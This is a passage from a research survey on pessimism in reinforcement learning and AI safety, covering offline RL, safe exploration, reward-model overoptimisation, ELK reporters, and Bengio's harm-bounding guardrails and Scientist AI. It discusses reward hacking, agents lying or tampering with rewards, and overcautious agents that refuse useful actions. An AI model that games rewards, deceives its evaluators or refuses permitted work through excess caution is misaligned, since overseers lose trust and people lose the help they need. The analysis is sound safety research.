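In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from existing records, such as a hospital's treatment histories, and can't try actions itself. This makes overestimated values a particular problem. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 0.65. An agent that could act would try the action with the highest estimate, get a worse result than predicted and correct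 the estimate, but an offline agent can't make this correction. The errors also compound, because the agent bases its estimate for each step on its estimates for later steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, an overestimate of 0.01 at every step can add up to 1, the whole range of possible values.

In 2021 Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved that a penalty solves this problem if it is at least as large as the error. The argument is easiest to follow for a single choice. Let $r(a)$ be the true value of an action, $\hat{r}(a)$ its estimate and $\Gamma(a)$ a penalty that is never smaller than the difference between them. If the agent picks the action $\hat{a}$ with the highest penalised estimate, and $a^*$ is the best action, then

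$$r(\hat{a})\ \ge\ \hat{r}(\hat{a})-\Gamma(\hat{a})\ \ge\ \hat{r}(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ r(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The middle step holds because of how the agent chose, and the other two because the penalty covers the error. Their method, *pessimistic value iteration*, applies this at each of $H$ steps, working backwards from the last. The total shortfall is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

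The average is over the situations that the best policy $\pi^*$ would reach, so the data need to cover only what that policy does. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of treatment A and 10 of treatment B, and the penalty is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ records. The agent loses at most 0.06 if A is the better treatment, however misleading the ten records of B are, but it may lose up to 0.63 if B is better.

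For simple statistical models, mathematicians can calculate a penalty that is, with high probability, at least as large as the error. No such formula is known for neural networks, so designers use substitutes. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL, 2020) lowers the estimated values of actions that are missing from the data. MOReL (2020) trains an ensemble of world-models and treats any action on which they disagree too much as leading to a terminal state with a very low reward. This is the closest that practical work has come to the disastrous copy in the 2020 theorem, except that disagreement, rather than novelty itself, triggers the disaster. RAMBO (2022) uses an adversary that alters the world-model to make the current policy do worse while still fitting the data.

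*Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), by Mohammedalamen and colleagues, makes the degree of pessimism adjustable. Their agent uses a neural ensemble to represent its uncertainty about reward. It samples $N$ possible reward functions and optimizes its policy for the average of the $k$ that are worst for that policy. If the sample were the three networks in the table, $k=1$ would give the minimum and $k=3$ the ordinary average. With $k=2$, plan A would be worth 0.575 and the familiar plan 0.59, so the agent would narrowly prefer the familiar plan. The paper showed that an agent can learn cautious behaviour this way, but only in simple test tasks. The algorithm keeps a separate entry for every state, and at every iteration it must evaluate its policy exactly to find the worst $k$ reward functions.

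### A driving test for two kinds of caution

A small offline experiment by Löhr and colleagues separates pessimism from ordinary risk aversion. An agent must drive a car across a grid to a target. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, consistent with a 10% risk in each cell. A longer route is safe but has a lower average reward because the detour is penalized. The agent plans from a fixed dataset with many observations of ordinary cells but only $k$ of each hazardous cell.

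The researchers compared three agents. The first maximises average reward using its best estimate of the crash risk, and it always takes the shortcut. The second uses the same estimate but is risk-averse, giving extra weight to the worst outcomes. It avoids the shortcut once it has seen enough crashes. But until the data contain a crash, it estimates the risk as zero and takes the shortcut through the hazard. This can easily happen, because ten observations of a cell with a 10% crash risk contain no crash 35% of the time.

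The third agent is also risk-averse, but it keeps every crash risk that fits the data reasonably well compared with the best estimate. If $k$ crossings produced no crash, the probability of that record is $(1-p)^k$ for a risk of $p$ and 1 for a risk of zero. If the agent keeps every $p$ for which this probability is at least 5%, the range includes risks of up to 26% per cell after ten safe crossings and about 3% after a hundred. This agent never crashed, whatever the number of observations.

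The third agent needed both kinds of caution, because pessimism gives no protection once the agent knows the odds. A purely pessimistic agent was not tested, but with enough data it would take the shortcut and crash on 27% of its drives.

An ensemble might not have helped here. Three networks trained on ten crash-free crossings would probably all predict a risk near zero, and their agreement would look like confidence. The third agent avoids this error because it bases its caution on how few crossings it has seen. Counting works in a grid, but not in complex environments where the same state rarely recurs.

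### Robots that explore

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an agent called SOOPER that learns by acting while a cautious policy stands by to take over. The cautious policy comes from a simulator or from old data and plays the part of the mentor. The designers define a cost, such as hitting an obstacle, and set a budget for the total discounted cost of an episode. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and then lets the cautious policy finish:

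$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c_t+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma_t\rVert\big)\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the predicted cost at each step and $\sigma_t$ is the world-model's uncertainty about what happens next. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost of 4 so far, the agent may act if it predicts a further cost of 5, but it has to hand over control if disagreement among its networks raises that prediction to 7.

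Wendl and colleagues use a penalty because finding the true worst case among all plausible world-models is intractable. They proved that the estimated cost is at least as high as the true worst case if the penalty is large enough, but the required penalty may be enormous. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state described by four numbers, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, their formula gives a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 3,000. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 3 to the cost of each step, when the highest real cost is 1.

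Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its safety budget in every episode, including early in training. The budget applies to the average cost over possible episodes, so a single bad crash doesn't count as a violation. The theorem assumes that the cautious policy is at least as safe as the best permitted policy from every state, and that the truth always lies within the world-model's error bars. The last assumption is the hardest to justify for neural networks. In practice, SOOPER bases its error bars on the standard deviation across an ensemble, which Wendl and colleagues found reliable in their tests.

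In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with a cautious policy trained under slightly wrong physics and then continued learning under the correct physics. It stayed within its budget throughout training in all five, and it did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within budget. It also worked when the cautious policy was trained on two million recorded steps of a navigation task, and when the agent's only input was small greyscale images.

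It then learned on a real remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions a second to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, it ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy and kept to the safety limit throughout.

SOOPER combines pessimism with optimism by giving the agent a bonus for visiting uncertain states when it plans inside its world-model, so it explores as widely as the safety rule permits. Simulated episodes end whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives only a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. This encourages it to find better plans that never trigger a handover, but some of those plans might avoid one only because the networks all wrongly predict that they are safe. Such errors are tolerable for a model car, because hitting a tyre produces data that correct them, but they would be worse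 where the first mistake is fatal. Ebtekar and Cohen note that combining optimism about opportunities with pessimism about dangers requires extra assumptions about the environment. SOOPER's designers supply some of that knowledge by defining the cost function.

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, apply pessimism to the agent's uncertainty about its own policy. Their method aims for a policy whose close neighbours also do well:

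$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\tilde\pi\in N(\pi)} J(\tilde\pi)$$

$N(\pi)$ contains the policies within a small KL divergence of $\pi$, and $J$ is reward minus a multiple of cost. At each training step, the algorithm finds the small change to the network that would hurt performance most. It calculates how to improve the changed network, then applies that improvement to the original network.

Mani and colleagues calculated that, with a small disturbance, an agent whose actions follow a bell curve learns more from rare bad actions than from rare good ones. A bad action three standard deviations from the average causes a correction about 30% larger than in ordinary training, while a good action equally far out is reinforced about 24% less. Common actions are almost unaffected.

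They also proved that, under a standard approximation, this amounts to planning for an unlucky but plausible version of the agent's own policy. If the agent has learned from $n$ independent samples and the disturbance has size $\delta$, that version lies $\sqrt{2n\delta}$ standard deviations below the average. With $\delta$ fixed at 0.005, this is 1 standard deviation for a hundred samples and 10 for ten thousand. The agent therefore becomes more pessimistic as it learns, even though its shrinking uncertainty would justify less pessimism. Mani and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that a version with constant pessimism also beats ordinary training. Nobody knows the right value of $n$, because successive moments in a robot's experience are far from independent.

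Researchers added SHAPO to several existing algorithms and tested them on two navigation tasks and two simulated walking robots, with five training runs each. It consistently improved safety, performance or both. It also made very unsafe episodes rarer, although in the harder walking task about one episode in twenty still ended in a fall. SHAPO responds to bad actions after the agent has tried them, so it makes accidents less frequent but offers little protection against the first one.

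Some recent work uses "pessimistic" to mean cautious about chance. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train robots with a human operator who steps in when something goes wrong. Operators are inconsistent about when they step in. Two of them each watched 100 videos of failures five times and marked when they would intervene. For both, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second, and for one, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

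GAINS predicts a range of possible returns for each action. The robot samples several actions and takes the one with the highest average return over the lower part of its range. When training the policy, GAINS also uses the lowest of several networks' estimates, now a routine precaution against overestimation. The complete system's task success rate was 22% higher than that of RLIF, which treats each intervention as a precise signal.

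The range of returns mostly reflects variation that more data wouldn't remove, such as differences in the operator's reaction time. For an action unlike anything in training, the network might predict a narrow range around the wrong value. Like RLIF, GAINS gives the robot an incentive to avoid interventions.

### Uncertainty far from the data

All these designs need an uncertainty estimate that grows as situations become less familiar. Löhr and colleagues tested whether estimates behave this way in a network that classifies blood cell images. They corrupted the test images with increasing severity and measured the range of plausible probabilities that different methods produced. For the existing methods, including several based on ensembles, the ranges grew only slightly while accuracy fell sharply. Löhr and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble members all learning from the same data,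 so that how much their predictions differ depends more on the training procedure than on the image.

Their own method compares each new image with the training images. It uses a trained network to turn every image into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, and counts the training images nearby, giving closer ones more weight. If this weighted count is $e$ and the nearby images suggest class probabilities $\hat{p}$, the plausible set contains every distribution $p$ with

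$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}\,\|\,p)\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e}$$

Suppose 90% of the nearby evidence points to a healthy cell and 10% to a diseased one, and $\alpha$ is 5%. If the evidence is worth 100 images, the plausible probability of disease could be as high as about 19%. If it is worth one image, the upper limit is about 97%. In the test with blood cells, these ranges widened as accuracy fell.

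The ensembles did much better in a different test, which measured only whether a method is more uncertain about an unfamiliar kind of image than about a familiar one. The networks were trained on one set of everyday photographs, and the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers. Given a random pair with one image of each kind, the best ensemble-based method was more uncertain about the unfamiliar image 97.2% of the time, and the new method 98.0%. With unfamiliar photographs that were more similar to the training set, the figures were 91.8% and 93.1%. So an ensemble can usually rank two inputs by how unfamiliar they are, even when it greatly understates how wrong it may be about both. That ranking is enough for an agent that asks for help with the least familiar 5% of cases, but not for one that subtracts a penalty, because the penalty has to be as large as the error.

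The embeddings reflect the differences between images that mattered for the network's original task, so something new and dangerous may get almost the same embedding as something familiar. The method would then count plenty of evidence and assign high confidence. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the embeddings as a limitation.

### Reward models for language models

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they usually score its answers with a second network, the *reward model*, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model's training data contains few unusual answers, so it overrates some of them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards those. This is one cause of *overoptimisation*, the eventual decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed.

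In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and maximised the lowest of their scores, which reduced overoptimisation. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members make similar mistakes on some kinds of answer. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, as one would expect if shared errors are the problem.

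Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, need no ensemble because they treat an answer's rarity as a sign of uncertainty. They start from a popular method called *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the one with the highest reward model score is returned. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are ordinary and score 0.5, and 10% are good and score 0.9. One answer in 10,000 is worthless, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 1. With $N=20$, the method returns a good answer 88% of the time and the worthless one 0.2% of the time. With $N=10{,}000$, it returns the worthless answer 63% of the time. The extra computation makes the result worse even though the reward model is almost perfect on average.

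Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. If the base model writes answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and the reward model gives it the score $\hat{r}(y)$, the new probability is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat{r}(y)-m}{b}\right)$$

The designers choose $b$, and larger values make the algorithm more cautious. The algorithm then sets the cutoff $m$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, $b=0.05$ gives a cutoff of about 0.49. The algorithm then gives a good answer 82% of the time and the worthless one about 0.1% of the time, however many answers it samples. This rule gives the best possible trade-off between predicted reward and chi-squared divergence from the base model, the stricter alternative to a KL penalty. But it would also limit a brilliant answer to about 0.1% if the base model writes that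 answer once in 10,000 times.

The guarantee depends on how well the base model covers good answers. For a policy $\pi^*$ that the algorithm should match, Huang and colleagues define

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the base model gives 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers. They proved that no way of choosing among sampled answers can guarantee a shortfall below $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon$, which is 0.125 for $C=100$ and $\epsilon=0.05$. With a suitable $b$, InferenceTimePessimism matches this limit up to a constant factor, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. They also constructed cases where best-of-N's shortfall grows roughly like $\sqrt{N}\,\epsilon$. But the suitable value of $b$ depends on $C$ and $\epsilon$, and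 developers usually don't know either one.

The measured benefit was smaller than the theory might suggest. Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on school mathematics, harder mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, with four reward models. With Microsoft's small language model Phi-3-Mini as the base, the method had a higher average than best-of-8,192 in eight of twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. The clearest gain was on school mathematics with the smallest reward model, where best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% and the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, both raised it by about 12–13%. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best $b$ for each case but kept $N$ fixed. In the example above, a well-chosen $N$ does about as well as pessimism,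 and Huang and colleagues' theory predicts much the same for tasks where answers are simply right or wrong.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model itself. Ebtekar and Cohen cite this work as evidence that engineers can train pessimism into neural networks. After ordinary training, the method (called PET) adjusts the reward model $r$ to solve

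$$\min_r\ \max_\pi\ \big(V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\eta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

The first part is how much better a policy $\pi$ scores than a reference policy, which imitates the answers in the data. $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the reward model's error in predicting the human comparisons, and $\eta$ sets how much that error counts. The reward model is therefore trained to give the best policy the lowest relative score it can without contradicting the data. Adversarial training of this kind is often unstable, but Xu and colleagues simplify it by allowing only policies that sample answers and pick the best one according to some reward model. Among these, the policy that uses $r$ itself always scores highest on $r$, so the algorithm doesn't need to train a separate policy against the reward model.

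They tested it on summaries of online posts, using language models with one billion parameters. A larger model then judged how often the results were better than summaries written by people:

| | Trained with a KL penalty | Trained without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Training without a KL penalty ruined the summaries when it used the ordinary reward model, but not when it used the pessimistic one. The best result is hardly better than the usual method's 40.2%, though, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without improving much on it. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the method reached 98.3% and the best alternative method reached 95.0%.

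The policy with the 40.8% result had moved far from the reference, to a KL divergence of 114. Picking the best of 64 samples, as the adversarial training did, gives a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 nats from the policy that generated them. The final policy therefore did well in regions that the adversary had probably never examined. This is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain it. The theorem applies only to policies that pick from samples, and only where the dataset covers what they do. It also assumes that the network can represent the true reward.

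A reward model of this kind scores only the text of an answer. It contains no hypotheses about how the scores reach the agent or how the agent could change them, so pessimism about the scores does not protect against reward tampering.

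## Can an agent be cautious without refusing to act?

A pessimistic language model can usually fall back on an ordinary answer, so it loses little usefulness by being cautious. The idealised agents, however, can run out of acceptable actions. In the 2020 forum post announcing his and Hutter's design, Cohen wrote that it was "not clear to me how useful the agent would be" if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust its safety.

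### What pessimism blocks

The 2020 safety theorem relies on false world-models in which all reward stops once some unprecedented event happens. Every harmless unprecedented event has such a model too. Suppose an agent that designs molecules could make a new toxin or a new antibiotic, and each event takes 40 bits to describe. If the agent halves a model's prior weight for every extra bit, both false models have about the same weight. Any $\beta$ high enough to guarantee that the agent won't make the toxin also stops it from making the antibiotic. Golden Handcuffs has the same problem with $L$.

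A mentor can end the agent's refusal to cause an event by causing that event first. This doesn't help when the goal is an antibiotic that no human chemist would ever find, which is the kind of result people want from an advanced agent.

The agent can still do new things that take a long time to describe. If its mentors have made thousands of new compounds, making another is routine, and a program that singles out the new one might need far more than 40 bits. So the agent treats simple novelties differently from complicated ones, regardless of whether they are harmful.

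With enough pessimism, every action leads to disaster in some plausible world-model. The 2020 agent then has to ask its mentor, and an agent without a mentor has no basis for choosing.

### Three ways to reduce the cost

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen proposes several remedies for excessive caution in an agent trained against an adversary that picks the worst world-model the data still allow. That world-model may be fanciful. Cohen's example is one in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

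One remedy is to add data. Suppose the adversary may choose any world-model whose total prediction error is within 10 bits of the minimum. If a model predicts a 10% chance of disaster on every Tuesday ferry, each safe trip adds about 0.15 bits to its error, so after 66 safe trips the adversary can no longer choose it. But the adversary can switch to a model in which the disasters start next Tuesday. Past trips provide no evidence against that model, so only its extra complexity counts against it.

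Another remedy is to add a penalty for complicated models to the adversary's error, so that designers can reduce the adversary's leeway until it excludes the fanciful stories. With a leeway of 20 bits, the adversary cannot use a ferry story with a 30-bit penalty, but it can still use a model with a 10-bit penalty in which operators punish even successful tampering. This works only if real dangers are simpler than superstitions, which nothing guarantees. If the realistic danger had a 40-bit penalty, any leeway that allowed it would also allow the ferry story. Cohen suggests looking for ways to make the unwanted models more complicated.

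The remaining remedy is to be pessimistic only about selected questions, such as "Am I telling a lie right now?" or "Am I tampering?", and to use ordinary averages for everything else. One way to write such a rule is

$$\max_a\left(\bar{V}(a)-\lambda\,\max_i P_i(\text{lie}\mid a)\right)$$

where $\bar{V}(a)$ is the average value of action $a$ over all world-models, $P_i(\text{lie}\mid a)$ is the probability that $a$ is a lie according to the plausible model $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer has an average value of 0.8 and three plausible models give it a 1%, 5% and 60% chance of being a lie. With $\lambda=1$ it scores 0.2. A blunt answer with a value of 0.5 and a worst-case chance of 2% scores 0.48, so the agent is blunt. It still takes the ferry, because a far-fetched story hardly changes an average.

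Selective pessimism is probably the most practical of these remedies, and SOOPER is already similarly pessimistic about a cost that its designers define. But selective pessimism gives up the main advantage of the 2020 theorem, which is that nobody has to define the disaster in advance. An agent that is pessimistic only about lying and tampering treats every other danger as an ordinary Bayesian agent would.

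### The safety case for honesty

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Cohen sketches one for the claim that a pessimistic agent will not lie:

1. Developers provide training data in which every lie earned the lowest possible reward.
2. The adversary can therefore choose a world-model in which all lies earn the lowest reward, including those that no human would notice.
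3. The agent trains in that world-model, where it can try out subtle lies and find that they don't pay.
4. So it learns not to lie, even if the most likely world-model predicts punishment only for lies that humans recognise.

Cohen argues that this avoids a common failure in which a trained agent meets a situation unlike its training and pursues the wrong goal. Here the agent has already met novel situations in the adversary's world. But the data contain no examples of lies too subtle for humans to catch, so the adversary has to generalise from crude lies to subtle ones. This makes the second step the weakest, because a world-model that punishes every lie would fit the data, but training still has to find it.

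The adversary's training does help, because the adversary learns to lower the reward whenever the agent earns reward for a subtle lie. But it has the same incentive to lower the reward for a surprising truth. Suppose the adversary needs 10 bits of leeway from the best model to punish subtle lies and 25 bits to punish surprising truths. With a leeway of 5 bits, subtle lies go unpunished. With 30 bits, the adversary can punish either lies or surprising truths but not both, and it might punish the truths. With 40 bits, both earn the lowest reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer the truth unless it can also decline to answer. The argument is secure only with a leeway between 10 and 25 bits, and Cohen offers no way to measure these thresholds in a real system.

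The first step may also fail. Cohen thinks it is easy to provide data in which lying is never rewarded, and that seems right for questions with known answers. But his agent keeps collecting data as it acts, and some of its lies may fool the people who score them. Suppose the world-model that predicts punishment for every lie still assigns a 1% chance to a good reward after one. Each successful lie in the data then counts 6.6 bits against this model. If the model has a leeway of 20 bits and has already used 10, two successful lies are enough to exclude it.

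### When refusing does harm

Cohen writes that an agent hampered too much by pessimism will fail gracefully rather than catastrophically. This is true of a research assistant that stops producing ideas, because people can carry on without it.

Suppose a self-driving car loses a tyre at high speed, and a guard program blocks any manoeuvre with more than a 1% chance of a serious crash under at least one plausible hypothesis. The worst-case chance of a serious crash is 5% for braking, 8% for pulling over and 40% for carrying on. If the guard treats carrying on as doing nothing, and so never checks it, it blocks braking and pulling over and leaves the car to carry on, which is the most dangerous option.

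Emergencies are usually unfamiliar, so a pessimistic system is most likely to refuse to act when refusing does the most harm. One commenter on Cohen's 2020 post described the agent as a conservative that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance". However, the 2020 agent does consider the worst case for inaction, as it does for any other plan. It can also hand over to its mentor, but that helps only if the mentor is awake and has time to act.

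A better guard would compare each action with doing nothing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define such a rule for an AI that answers questions. They point out that the rule assumes withholding an answer is the conservative choice. Where abstaining is risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and an agent that acts in the world needs a conservative default action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, suggest that a guard could hand control to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrow limits, or defer to humans. For the car, the fallback might be a well-tested emergency stop. An overcautious agent therefore fails safely only if somebody has prepared a fallback that works in the emergency, and people who have relied on an agent for years may no longer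 have one.

### Asking several reporters

Cohen also applies pessimism to *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. People watch the diamond on video and label each clip "present" or "gone". Developers then train a second network, the *reporter*, to predict these labels from the first AI's internal state.

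Two different reporters fit the labels. A *direct translator* reports whether the AI's internal state represents the diamond as present. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would think. They agree until a thief steals the diamond and fools the camera. The human simulator then answers "present", while the direct translator answers "gone". Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other wins by finding a bad reporter that the method would also favour.

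Cohen proposes keeping many reporters that fit the labels and raising the alarm if any of them answers "gone". The bad reporters then do no harm as long as the group includes a direct translator. Alternatively, developers can train a single reporter with a small penalty for answering "present", so that it answers "gone" wherever the plausible reporters disagree.

The method fails if the group contains no direct translator. Training a hundred networks on the same labels might produce a hundred human simulators, for the same reason that ensembles share errors. Mistakes in the labels make this failure more likely. If 20 of 10,000 training clips show thefts that nobody noticed, the direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000. A developer who keeps only reporters with fewer than ten errors would then discard the direct translator.

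Loosening the standard brings false alarms. If each of 100 reporters wrongly answers "gone" on 1% of new clips, independently of the others, the alarm goes off on 63% of clips where the diamond is safe. Cohen again proposes making the bad models more complex. Many earlier ELK proposals failed to rule out bad reporters but forced them to be more complex, which would raise the direct translator's rank and allow a smaller group of reporters.

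### Bounding the chance of harm

A guard can apply the same pessimism to another system's actions. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Bengio calls current safety tests useful but insufficient and asks for methods that would make an AI provably unlikely to take a harmful action. He was introducing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (UAI 2025), in which he and his colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote can miss a danger that only the correct member sees, while the most worried member's estimate of the danger is always at least as high as the correct member's.

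Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guard first selects a plausible set with the same rule as the 2021 imitator, which keeps more theories when $\alpha$ is smaller. Let $H_t$ stand for harm at time $t$, $x_t$ for the proposed action and its context, $\tau^*$ for the true theory and $w(\tau^*)$ for its prior weight. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every time and for every proposed action,

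$$P(H_t\mid h_{<t},x_t,\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\,\in\,\text{plausible set}}P(H_t\mid h_{<t},x_t,\tau)$$

The proof uses the martingale argument from the 2020 safety theorem to show that the true theory probably never leaves the set. The guard blocks an action if the right-hand side exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an AI agent proposes a software patch, and three theories give different chances of a serious outage. Theory A has a posterior weight of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance, B has 9% and predicts 2%, and C has 1% and predicts 40%. The average prediction is 0.67%, so a guard that used the average with a threshold of 1% would allow the patch. The pessimistic guard's decision depends on $\alpha$:

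| $\alpha$ | Theories kept | Highest chance of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.1% | Allow |
| 0.05 | A, B | 2% | Block |
| 0.004 | A, B, C | 40% | Block |

If the true theory had a prior weight of 5% and the designers accepted a 10% chance of failure, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.005, so the guarantee would hold only for the last row. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the bound, asks whether anyone can enforce conditions like these without assuming what the guarantee is supposed to establish. The condition on $\alpha$ is a good example, because designers who don't know the true theory can't look up its prior weight.

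Bengio and colleagues also proved a simpler bound for independent data drawn from a fixed distribution. In that case, the guard needs only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. But the bound holds only after enough data, and there is no general rule for how much is enough. It also assumes independent data, which an agent that learns as it acts doesn't produce.

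### The exploding bandit

To test the guards, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses among ten options up to 25 times. Each option has ten features that are either on or off. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and an option's average reward is the number of those features it has on. Each actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. A reward above a set limit causes an explosion and ends the episode. The researchers set the limit at about 4.1, the expected value of the best option's average reward. The options with the highest average rewards are therefore the most likely to cause an explosion, which imitates a conflict between reward and safety.

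Each guard was tested for 10,000 episodes. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the pessimistic guard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but also earned little reward. Raising the harm threshold didn't change this much. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guard rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guard that used the posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The threshold can also be too high. With a threshold of 10%, even a guard given the true theory allowed many deaths, since an agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, dies 93% of the time.

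This set-up makes it easy to calculate how much the guarantee restricts the agent. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists with equal prior weights, so the theorem guarantees something only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. With $\alpha$ that small, the plausible set initially contains every list, including the one with all ten features. If the threshold is 10%, the guard must therefore block any option with more than two features on. In about 57% of episodes, all ten options have more than two, so the guard blocks everything before the first move. A guard that used the average would allow up to four features and would block everything at the start in fewer than 1% of episodes.

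A larger $\alpha$ reduces both overcaution and protection. Bengio and colleagues found that a guard with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true probability of harm was 50%. They list overcaution first among their open problems, because some simple theories may classify harmless actions as harmful however much data the agent collects. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, but this is again limited by what mentors can demonstrate.

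### Scientist AI as a guardrail

The harm bound belongs to a larger project called Scientist AI. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe a system that explains data and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. One use would be as a guard that checks the actions another AI proposes. The guard would consider several interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the chance that an action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high. When its estimates are uncertain, it should apply a stricter threshold. It must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so that the other AI can't easily get around it. In the short term, the researchers planned to build such a guard by adapting existing language models.

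According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with \$40 million from philanthropic backers to build this kind of AI. In July 2026 its researchers published a formal safety case for the part of the system that makes predictions, the Predictor. Its guardrail compares the predicted chance of harm $H$ if the system releases an answer with the chance if it abstains:

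$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{abstain}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, and the guardrail withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.1% has a $\Delta$ of 2.3, while one that raises it from 10% to 11% has a $\Delta$ of 0.11. A threshold of 1 would block the first answer and allow the second, although the second adds eleven times as much probability of harm. So the rule is stricter when harm is unlikely than when it is already likely.

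This rule uses a single estimate, which should be close to the posterior average, instead of the maximum over theories, and it sets a cautious threshold to allow for errors. In the software patch example, the estimate is 0.67% instead of 40%. An agent using this rule should therefore refuse far less often, but a theory with little weight can no longer block an action on its own.

Much then depends on whether the Predictor's estimates are honest. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount over the whole deployment. They proved that

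$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by prediction error. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If the share is at most one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million.

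They argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers. They also expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a bound on $C_{\text{bad}}$ rather than deriving one. The argument also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, and agents built on top of the Predictor. And it measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, so it gives little weight to hazards with only slight support in the data, which are the kind pessimism was meant to protect against.

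The Predictor also faces the problem of the diamond. A forum post that introduced the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues says that estimating harm well probably requires solving ELK. Scientist AI labels most of its training text as claims that somebody made, so that "someone wrote that the diamond is there" and "the diamond is there" are separate statements with separate probabilities. Asking about the second should produce the direct translator's answer. The 2026 safety case says that this solves only part of the problem, because the network may hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

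*AI Safety* (September 2026) treats the guardrail as one layer of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero makes the more ambitious claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of the Predictor, since the same training that makes its estimates accurate also discourages deception. But the guardrail still needs a threshold, and unless the estimates are perfect, a stricter threshold will block more harmless actions as well as more harmful ones.
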